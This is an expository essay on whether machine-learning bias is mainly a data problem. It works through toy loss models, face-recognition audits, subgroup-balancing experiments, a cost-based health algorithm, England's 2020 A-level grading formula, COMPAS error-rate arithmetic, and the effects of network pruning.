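Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, θ, and a squared loss. Group A makes up 90 percent of the examples and needs a setting of 0, so its loss is θ². Group B makes up 10 percent and needs a setting of 1, so its loss is (θ − 1)². Training minimises

0.9θ² + 0.1(θ − 1)²

The slope of this curve is 1.8θ + 0.2(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.1. Group A's loss is then 0.01 and group B's is 0.81. Ten times as many examples in the same proportions would not change these results, because the formula depends only on each group's share of the data.

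LeCun's remedy gives both groups a weight of 0.5. The best setting is then 0.5, and both groups have the same loss, 0.25. But group A's loss is 25 times what it was, and the average loss over the original population has risen from 0.09 to 0.25.

A larger model has two adjustable numbers, one for each group. It can use 0 for group A and 1 for group B, which reduces both losses to zero. Shares of 90 and 10 percent then lead to the same result as 50 and 50, because the weights multiply zeros. The data doesn't need group labels as long as the inputs reveal the difference, which photographs of faces often do. How much an imbalance hurts therefore depends on the model's *capacity*, the range of rules it can represent. With the same data, the gap between the groups' losses is 0.80 for the small model and zero for the larger one.

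*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) distinguishes *representation bias*, where the data contain too few examples of some kind, from *aggregation bias*, where one model has to serve groups that need different rules. It places representation bias under data collection and aggregation bias under the choice and training of the model. The one-number model has both biases, and fixing either one closes the gap, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

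A defender of LeCun can reply that today's networks have millions of adjustable numbers or more, so they should rarely have to make such a compromise. The remaining problem would then be a shortage of examples, which is a problem with the data.

### How many examples a group needs

A network with enough capacity can get all 100 training photographs of a small group right and still fail on new faces from that group. Its performance on them depends on how many examples of the group it learned from, as well as their share of the training data.

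*Representation Matters* (2021), by Esther Rolf and colleagues, models this with a formula for each group's error. In simplified notation it is

error ≈ A/n_gᵖ + B/nᑫ + C

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The first term shrinks only when examples from the group itself are added, but the second shrinks when examples from any group are added, because a network can learn much about faces in general from any face. C is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and they can differ from group to group.

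Suppose only the first term matters, and a group's error rate is 10 divided by the number of photographs of that group. A developer can collect at most 1,000 photographs, and 90 percent of the system's future users belong to the larger group.

| Photographs (larger / smaller group) | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Average error over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 1.1% | 10% | 2.0% |
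| 750 / 250 | 1.3% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 500 / 500 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

Copying the population's proportions is a poor choice here even if the only goal is a low average error, because the network learns far more from the 101st photograph of the smaller group than from the 901st of the larger one. The balanced dataset does not minimise the average error either. It makes the two groups' errors equal only because this example assumes that both groups are equally hard to learn.

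Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), however, report in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that the best mix in Rolf's experiments varied between datasets and tasks and was not always a balanced one. They also tried to fit formulas of this type to their own results and found that small changes in the data altered the estimates a lot. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding why numbers matter than for deciding how many photographs to collect.

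### Gender Shades and its re-audit

The best-known evidence that commercial systems fail some groups comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African countries, including Senegal, and three Nordic countries. They then ran the photographs through three commercial services that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They also examined two standard collections of test faces and found that 79.6 percent of the people in one and 86.2 percent in the other had lighter skin. A company that checked its product on such a collection could easily miss poor performance on darker-skinned faces.

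Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies had updated their products, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2018 study | Darker-skinned women, 2019 study | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 study | Lighter-skinned men, 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
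| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The error rates for darker-skinned women fell steeply, and those for lighter-skinned men did not rise. The services could therefore improve for one group without getting worse for another, like the model with two adjustable numbers and unlike the model with one. Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier study had not named, still had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for darker-skinned women. That makes it less likely that the whole industry had simply improved in the meantime.

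The re-audit can't show that better data cure bias, though people often take it as proof. The auditors saw only the products' outputs. Microsoft, the most successful case, said that it had expanded its training data and also improved the classifier, so nobody outside the company knows how much each change contributed.

### Face recognition and the developer's country

Guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people had widely cited studies of gender guessing as evidence against face recognition. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and tested 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa and immigration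 applications, and border crossings.

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A *false positive* is a match between two different people, and a *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of one person. If the system controls an office door, a false positive lets in a stranger and a false negative keeps out an employee.

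False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False positive rates on the good-quality application photographs were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. But some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. In slides about the study, NIST says that some Chinese algorithms made more false matches in Europe.

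This reversal resembles LeCun's Senegal prediction, if developers in China train on more Chinese faces than developers elsewhere do. A plausible mechanism is that a network trained on few faces from a group learns few of the details that distinguish its members, so it gives pairs of different people high similarity scores that pass the threshold for a match. In NIST's press release, Grother called the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data may lead to fairer outcomes.

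NIST did not train any of the algorithms, though, or investigate why their errors differed. A developer's country is only a proxy for the faces in its training data. Developers in China may also test their designs on Chinese faces and keep the ones that do well, which would produce the same reversal if David Ha is right about how researchers select architectures. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to retrain the same algorithm on different faces.

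Other results from the study are harder to explain by the racial mix of the training data:

- Women had more false positives than men, usually 2 to 5 times as many, for most algorithms and sets of photographs. The oldest and youngest people also had more, whatever their country of birth. Either nearly every developer has too few such faces, or these faces are harder to tell apart.
- In mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates, perhaps because less time had passed between their photographs. In the poorer border-crossing pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. The algorithms had not changed, so their training data cannot account for the difference between the two sets of pictures. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks newer algorithms, gives underexposed photographs of dark skin as one way in which a camera can cause false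 negatives.

Some algorithms for searching large collections of photographs had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and the fairest of these were also among the most accurate. As with the updated gender classifiers, accuracy for one group did not require lower accuracy for another.

The gaps have persisted since 2019. For its current table of one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. It then reports the best and worst rates among 50 groups, formed from five regions, five age bands and two sexes. Grother (2026) reports in *Face Recognition*, a June presentation, that false match rates still depend on demographic group for most submitted algorithms. His example, a March 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, falsely matched about 1 in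 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

The first and last of these rates differ by a factor of more than 200, but the groups differ in region, sex and age, so the gap can't be attributed to race alone. False matches can do serious harm in police work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

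### Experiments that change only the mix

Audits compare finished products, which differ in many ways at once. A better way to test the general claim is to train the same model several times, changing only the proportions of the groups in the training data.

An experiment that changes the mix of training data can easily change the amount too. BUPT-Balancedface, a widely used collection of training faces, has about 300,000 pictures of 7,000 people for each of four groups, which it labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. *Frequency Matters* (2025) trained one model on the whole collection and four more with a different group left out of each. Those four models learned from about 900,000 pictures and the full one from about 1.2 million, so they differ in the amount of data as well as the mix.

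Alloula and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the total number of examples and building 11 training sets for each pair of groups, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. In their main experiments, they trained a model on a random part of a dataset, retrained its last layer on each of the 11 mixes, and averaged the results over nine runs. The tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, detecting skin lesions, spotting toxic comments, and telling odd handwritten digits from even ones.

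The results varied widely. A model retrained on no X-rays of older patients did as well on them as one retrained on nothing else. On the skin pictures, which came from several sources, accuracy on one source was almost 10 percent lower when the retraining left that source out. Whether a group was the smallest or worst served also did not predict whether it would benefit from a larger share of the data. X-rays of patients with support devices such as tubes made up less than a fifth of the original set, yet the model got no better on them as their share grew.

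The experiment with digits suggests why. The researchers coloured the digits red or green and trained a network to say whether each was odd or even. Colour does not affect the answer, and the network did about equally well on green digits whether or not it had been retrained on any. But when the researchers reduced the share of digits above five, accuracy on those digits fell sharply, because training the network to label a 2 as even does not help it label an 8. In terms of the earlier example, red and green digits need the same setting of θ, while low and high digits need different ones.

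Alloula and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Just before a network answers, it has reduced each picture to a list of numbers. If the lists for two groups look alike once the correct answer is fixed, the groups share a rule and their proportions should not matter much. The paper measures the difference by *total variation distance*, which is 0 when the two groups' lists have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap at all. It proves that if this distance is at most ε, then

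change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

when a developer retrains only the last layer on a different mix of groups. With ε = 0.02 and unchanged overall accuracy, no mix can raise or lower a group's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

The guarantee only limits how large a change can be. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which allows a change of up to 34 points but does not mean there will be one. In the experiments, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when the team retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch. The effects in those cases were up to ten times as large as when it trained only the last layer. Adding a term to the loss that pushed the groups' lists closer together made one model less sensitive to the mix, but its accuracy had barely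 depended on the mix to begin with.

Alloula and colleagues retrained two large radiology models, each already trained on over a million images. Balancing the new data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type of scan or the angle of the image improved average group accuracy by about 3 points. They also cite two earlier studies of medical images in which accuracy for female patients stayed flat, and sometimes fell, as the share of female patients rose. If a model does badly on a group in such a case, adding more of its members is the wrong fix. The fault may still lie in the data, but in something other than the group's share of it, such as poor images or wrong labels.

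Faces are a harder case, since telling people apart depends on details that may vary between groups. Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues trained face recognition models on different racial mixes for *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). They found that training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a balanced set, and so did training on mixes with extra African faces. This supports LeCun's view that the data matter, but it is evidence against fixing the data by including every group equally often. If a model needs more examples to learn to recognize one group's faces, training on equal numbers will leave it less accurate on that group.

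Training on more faces from a group does not always improve results for that group, either. *Gone With the Bits* retrained several image-compression networks on African faces only. This reduced racial bias in one network and had no significant effect on the others. If a network trained only on African faces still handles them worse than other faces, the racial mix of its training set can't be the whole explanation.

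Face generators reflect their training data more closely. Maluleke and colleagues found that their generators reproduced the racial mix of the training faces, and that the best-looking faces of each race came from generators trained on many faces of that race. But raters consistently preferred the generated white faces to the Black ones, so a developer who uses such ratings to choose a model could bring back a bias that balanced data had removed.

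### What balancing can and cannot fix

Developers who cannot collect more data have to balance what they have. They can repeat or reweight examples of the smaller groups, or discard examples of the larger ones. Repeating and reweighting are equivalent in theory. If a dataset has 900 pictures of one group and 100 of another, showing each of the 100 nine times produces the same average loss as multiplying its loss by nine. This supports Alex Rubinsteyn's reply to LeCun. The statistician Kareem Carr made a related point in the thread that The Gradient collected, calling the whole argument "dumb" because changing the data and changing the algorithm are both solutions.

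Balancing can work very well when a lopsided dataset contains a misleading clue. A common test trains a network to recognise blond hair using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Women appear in 58 percent of the 162,770 training pictures, but they make up 94 percent of the blond people, and only 1,387 pictures show blond men. A network can do well on average by treating signs of femininity as evidence of blond hair, but it then misclassifies many blond men.

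In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with more elaborate methods on this and similar datasets, measuring each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst. Discarding or reweighting examples did about as well as the best specialised methods, trained faster, and needed no extra settings. This is good evidence for LeCun's remedy, and it fits his explanation that balancing forces a network to use the relevant features. When there are as many men as women among both blond and dark-haired people, a network can't use a person's sex to predict hair colour.

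However, evening up the numbers of men and women in CelebA would leave the misleading clue in place, because the categories that need equal frequencies are the four combinations of sex and hair colour. LeCun did not specify in his tweet which categories he meant. Discarding pictures until each combination has 1,387 leaves about 5,500 of the original 162,770. Reweighting keeps all the pictures, but if a network already fits every training example perfectly, giving some examples larger weights does not change which settings are best, as the model with two adjustable numbers illustrates.

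Even a balanced dataset may not prevent bias. For *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Tianlu Wang and colleagues trained networks to name the objects and activities in photographs. They then trained a second program to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from the network's answers alone. If it guesses better than it could from the true labels, the network has added an association with gender that the labels do not contain. When the team selected data in which each label appeared equally often with men and with women, the networks still strengthened the association about as much as with unbalanced data.

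A likely reason is that photographs contain many things nobody has labelled. Suppose half the pictures of cooking show men and half show women, but children appear mainly in the pictures with women. The network can learn to connect children with cooking, and through them women with cooking, even though the numbers of men and women are equal. One could call this a fault in the data, since a dataset balanced in every respect would not have it, but people cannot balance features they have not listed. Yoav Goldberg similarly objected that a perfectly unbiased dataset is practically impossible to make.

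Balancing also depends on knowing who belongs to which group. Idrissi and colleagues found that this information mattered less during training than afterwards, when developers choose which version of a model to keep. A developer without any group labels cannot tell which version works best for the worst-off group.

Where labels exist, they are often crude. BUPT-Balancedface sorts people into four groups using a label based on skin tone, according to *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), which explores continuous ethnicity labels as an alternative. A collection with equal numbers of "Asian" and "African" faces could include almost no one from Indonesia or Ethiopia. Newer work still uses the same four categories, including *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), which leaves attributes other than ethnicity for future work.

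Balancing a dataset on more attributes at once quickly reduces the number of pictures it can keep. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of programs that recognise facial expressions, balanced its pictures by discarding some until every expression had equal numbers from each group. It did this separately for gender and for race because it had too few pictures to balance both together. For example, four ethnic groups, two sexes and five age bands make 40 combinations. If the rarest combination has 50 pictures, a dataset balanced by discarding pictures can hold only 2,000.

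Alloula and colleagues warn that crude groups can also hide the effects of a dataset's make-up. If a model's accuracy does not depend on the proportions of white and non-white people in the training data, it may still depend on the proportions of particular ethnic groups within those categories. They add that developers could misuse results like theirs as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised people.

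## When the data are complete but the system predicts the wrong thing

Collecting more examples or rebalancing them doesn't change what a system learns to predict. Developers choose that target, usually by picking one column of a dataset as the *label*, the answer the system should give for each example. If the label is a poor stand-in for what people want to know, a system can predict it accurately for every group and still treat the groups unequally.

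### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from one large hospital. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author, is the economist whose article on fixing biased algorithms LeCun shared that December.

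The hospital automatically picked out patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

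Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs, because the health system spent $1,801 less a year per Black patient than per white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper suggests several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. Suppose care costs $2,000 per illness for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five both cost $8,000, so even a perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score.

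Statisticians would ask whether the score R is *calibrated* across races for some outcome Y, meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

This was roughly true when Y was cost but false when Y was illness. In the example with $2,000 and $1,600, it cannot be true for both cost and illness.

Data from more patients would not have helped. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 people and found the same bias. Equal numbers of Black and white patients would not have helped either, because the algorithm would still have learned to predict costs.

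Obermeyer and colleagues therefore changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's records, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
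| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost raised the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 percent, but the model found fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that wanted the programme mainly to save money could defend predicting cost, and the paper calls the manufacturer's choice reasonable.

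The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but the 46.5 percent comes from a simulation. The team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Nobody can do this without knowing how ill each patient will become, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

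The count of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect label because it includes only diagnosed illnesses, and patients who see doctors less often may have more that are undiagnosed. But laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the evidence of bias does not depend on this count alone.

Human review did little to correct the scores. Doctors could consider anyone in the top 45 percent of scores, and 19.2 percent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses from each score band would have given 26.9 percent.

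The team then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined illness and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. In the manufacturer's records, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### England's A-level algorithm

In March 2020 the government cancelled A levels, the exams that decide most English pupils' university places, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers estimated generously, giving the top grade, A*, to 13.9 percent of entries, compared with 7.7 percent in 2019.

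Ofqual decided to standardise the grades with a formula. Ofqual (2020), in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, illustrates it with a school that has 35 pupils in one subject. For grade B or better, the nine steps are:

1. Look up the school's record. Over the previous three years, 42.7 percent of its pupils got a B or better.
2. Build a national table showing how pupils with different exam results at 16 went on to do at A level.
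3. Use the table to predict how the school's past pupils should have done. The answer is 38.3 percent.
4. Do the same for the 2020 pupils. The answer is 43.7 percent, so this year's group is a little stronger.
5. Find the proportion of pupils whose results at 16 are on file, using the lower of the past and current figures. Here it is 0.89.
6. Adjust the school's record by the difference between the two predictions, scaled by that proportion: 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 percent.
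7. Hand out grades in order of the teachers' ranking. Since 47.5 percent of 35 is 16.6, the top 17 pupils get a B or better.
8. Give each pupil a notional mark that reflects how close they are to the next grade.
9. Set national grade boundaries on these marks so that results across the country match a statistical prediction. This can move pupils near a boundary up or down.

Ofqual did not use the teachers' estimated grades in these steps, except for small groups, where there were too few past results to predict the next ones well. If a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, averaged over current and past entries, Ofqual gave some weight to the teachers' grades. For the smallest groups, it used only the teachers' grades.

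Of 718,276 A-level grades, Ofqual left 58.7 percent as the teachers had estimated them, lowered 39.1 percent and raised 2.2 percent. Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives, and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. The exception for small groups is a likely cause, since private schools tend to have smaller classes. The differences between subjects fit this explanation. The share of A and A* grades rose by 13.3 points in German, where about 70 percent of schools had very small groups, and by 0.5 points in psychology, where 8 percent did.

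Stinson writes that grades went up on average at private schools and went down at state schools in poor areas. Ofqual's figures support the weaker claim that private schools' results improved the most from 2019. Every type of school did better than in 2019, and very few grades rose above the teachers' estimates.

Her main argument does not depend on this. She says the school records were not the problem, because they included every school's results, and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. She also accepts that past results can be a reasonable basis for adjusting teachers' grades. She objects that the model tied individual grades too closely to each school's history. In Ofqual's example, 4 of the school's 89 past pupils had failed, and at step 7 the formula fails the lowest-ranked of the 35 pupils in 2020, however good that pupil's work is.

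Stinson adds that a pupil could not get an A* if nobody at the school had ever had one. This is a little too strong, because step 6 allows more top grades when the new pupils did better at 16 than earlier ones. But one brilliant pupil in an ordinary year group would hardly change the prediction. Improving schools were also at a disadvantage, because Ofqual had decided after a consultation not to include trends of improvement in the model.

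More records would only have described each school's past more precisely. The formula predicted the results of a group, whereas a grade should show what one person has achieved. Ofqual had teachers' estimates and results at 16 for each pupil, but the formula used the results at 16 only to describe the group.

Ofqual checked whether grades were related to pupils' backgrounds in the same way as in 2018 and 2019, and reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias. This is reasonable evidence that the formula did not widen the average gaps between groups. But a formula would also pass this check if it preserved old gaps or was unfair to exceptional pupils at weak schools. After protests, pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

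LeCun could fairly point out that his general claim was about deep learning and that Ofqual's staff designed this formula by hand. The case is still relevant to the dispute because a neural network trained to predict a school's results would also have predicted the group's performance rather than each student's.

### Accurate data, unequal outcomes

Stinson compares two cases of sorting people by surname. At a university exam she supervised, alphabetical order had put about 80 students with surnames starting with Z in one hall. All but one were Asian, but the sorting did no harm because the hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others. When Toronto school boards assigned pupils to online classes by surname, pupils' places in the alphabet determined who would wait for a teacher. The boards could have avoided the racial pattern by drawing names at random, without changing any of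 their records.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, gave another example after colleagues asked him about the exchange between LeCun and Gebru. In *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, he imagines a system that helps payday lenders set interest rates on small, short-term loans to people on low incomes. Its data, algorithms and models are all free of unfair discrimination. In California, a lender can charge 459 percent annual interest on a $100 loan for 14 days, or about $17.60 in interest. Black Americans use such loans disproportionately, so Ng concludes that even a fair algorithm would hurt them most.

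A defender of LeCun can answer that the system is a bad product but not a biased one, since it treats two borrowers in the same position alike. That seems right, but anyone who gives this answer concedes Gebru's point about harms.

### When groups have different base rates

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the errors of COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant in the United States is to reoffend, fell unequally on Black and white defendants. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) showed that such differences follow mathematically when a tool predicts equally well for both groups, by one measure, but the groups reoffend at different rates.

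The argument uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of people who reoffend.
- *Precision*, or PPV, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- The *miss rate*, or FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
- The *false positive rate*, or FPR, is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend.

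In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. These people make up a share PPV of everyone it flags. For each correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is

pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now take two groups of 1,000 people, and suppose the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

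| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second. The longer version of the paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), gives recidivism rates in the COMPAS data of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

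The identity proves that if base rates differ, no tool that makes false positives can have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate in both groups, whatever its training data or architecture. Better data can still shrink the gap in false positive rates. If precision rises to 0.95 in the example, they fall to about 0.04 and 0.01.

The identity does not prove that a tool is fair or that arithmetic explains all of a gap found in practice, since a tool can also predict less well for one group. False positive rates also don't have to differ. A developer could aim for a false positive rate of 0.1 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, but precision would then be 0.89 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. People have to decide which of these measures to make equal. The base rates are also inputs to the identity, and they may come from biased records.

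### How far the word "data" stretches

A defender of LeCun can say that several of these cases are data problems, because training data include labels and a bad label is therefore a fault in the data. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", meaning the labels, and that fixing the health algorithm does not require a new way of fitting it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) likewise treats label bias as a kind of data bias. Its examples include crime records, which are skewed against Black Americans because police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods.

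The same reply applies to some differences in base rates. Suppose 30 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch two thirds of the reoffenders in one group and one third in the other. The recorded base rates will then be 20 and 10 percent. A tool trained on these records will predict more reoffending in the first group, even though the difference in the records comes entirely from policing.

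The defender's reply is fair, but *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier conference abstract about the health algorithm, says the root cause of the same fault is not "the underlying data, but the algorithm's objective function itself". It says the problem came from the choice of labels, not their measurement. The bias would remain even if all the hospital's cost figures were correct. LeCun's own list of five causes also listed the objective and the data separately.

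Training minimises the average of ℓ(f(x), y), where x is the input, f(x) the prediction, y the label and ℓ the loss for one example. Replacing cost with illness changes y, which is both a column in the dataset and part of what training minimises, so mathematically it can be described equally well as a change to the data or to the objective.

The fix an engineer should expect to work depends on what "data problem" means. If it means too few examples or the wrong mix of groups, then collecting or balancing examples should reduce the bias. The manufacturer's 3.7 million records show that this is wrong for the health algorithm. If the phrase also covers labels, then changing only the label should reduce the bias, and it did, by 84 percent. This wider claim can still be tested, but it doesn't support LeCun's remedy of showing each category equally often, because that leaves every label unchanged.

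Even the wider claim does not cover the Toronto surnames, England's school records or Ng's lender, where no labels were wrong. To include them, a defender would have to call accurate records faulty because they describe an unequal society. In the hospital's records, Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2. That difference may well reflect past injustice, but a dataset that left it out would make the patients who most need help harder to find. If "data problem" covers every trace of inequality, no experiment could count against the general claim, and an engineer could no longer tell from the phrase what to change.

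Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the re-audit of commercial face classifiers, does not go nearly that far. According to Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is*, she counts biased measurement as a fault in the data but treats decisions about how to conceive and codify a task as a separate source of bias. By that standard, arrest records that reflect uneven policing are a data problem, but the decision to predict cost is not.

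*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a statistical test for finding algorithms that do not predict what their developers intended. If an algorithm fails the test, the paper advises revisiting how the developers formulated the problem, regardless of the results of any fairness evaluation. This advice is sensible, since the health algorithm would have passed a fairness evaluation that compared predicted with actual costs.

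*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a method for measuring accuracy on one outcome and fairness on another, using chronic illness and cost of care as its example. It also deals with outcomes known only for some people. A lender, for instance, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Its records can be complete for every borrower and still not show whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and rebalancing the data on borrowers cannot supply that information.

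## How training choices shift errors between groups

After the data and labels are settled, an engineer still has to choose how long to train the network, how strongly to limit memorisation of the training examples, whether to protect the privacy of the people in the data, and how much to shrink the network to fit on a phone. Engineers usually make these choices by comparing average accuracy. If one of these choices moves errors from one group to another while the data stay the same, it is a source of bias that LeCun's argument for the general claim left out.

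### Hooker's case against the "data problem"

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google Brain, attacks the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Resampling or reweighting the data works only if developers know in advance which groups the system will treat badly, and have labels for those groups and for every feature that can stand in for them.
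2. With real datasets, developers can seldom meet either condition.
3. Some bias will therefore stay in the data, and the harm it does depends on how the model's design interacts with it.
4. Design choices favour some outcomes over others. The usual loss functions reward average accuracy, and nothing in them protects any particular group.
5. Choices that keep the average high often cost accuracy on rare features, and the features of protected groups are often rare.
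6. Changing the design can therefore reduce harm, often with less effort than labelling everything.

Race labels are often wrong or missing because datasets use inconsistent categories and many people find requests for this information intrusive. Leaving the labels out doesn't prevent an algorithm from using race, because it can infer a person's race from other features, such as their postcode.

For the fourth step, Hooker compares training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. The comparison fits a network with no spare capacity. But the earlier model with two adjustable numbers reduced both groups' losses to zero, so only experiments can show whether a particular choice makes results worse for any group.

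An engineer also needs group labels to tell which design is fairest, which weakens the last step. But she needs them only for her test examples, and labelling those takes much less work than labelling all the training data.

The position Hooker argues against is also more extreme than LeCun's general claim that data is the primary, but not the only, source of bias. She grants that the biases she lists trace back to groups having too many or too few examples, and she does not want anyone to ignore the data. She disagrees with LeCun about how much design adds to the bias.

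### Shrinking a network

Large networks are slow and need a lot of memory, so companies compress them. *Pruning* removes most of a network's adjustable numbers, or weights, usually the ones closest to zero. *Quantisation* keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely, for example in 8 bits. Weights that help with only a few unusual pictures add little to average accuracy, so a network can lose many of them before the average drops noticeably.

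Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested this on the CelebA blond-hair task, in which blond men are rare. They trained 30 networks at each level of compression to average out chance differences. Pruning 95 percent of the networks' weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. The errors changed as follows, with the figures for the pruned networks calculated from the increases the paper reports.

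| | Men, full network | Men, 95% pruned | Women, full network | Women, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other hair called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which false positives rose by 49.54 percent for men and 6.32 percent for women. These relative figures make the effect on men look larger than it is, because the absolute increase was less than half a percentage point. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes, and false negatives rose more for women. The rarity of blond men also does not easily explain the first row, because the false positives are men wrongly classified as blond, and the dataset has plenty of men who are not blond.

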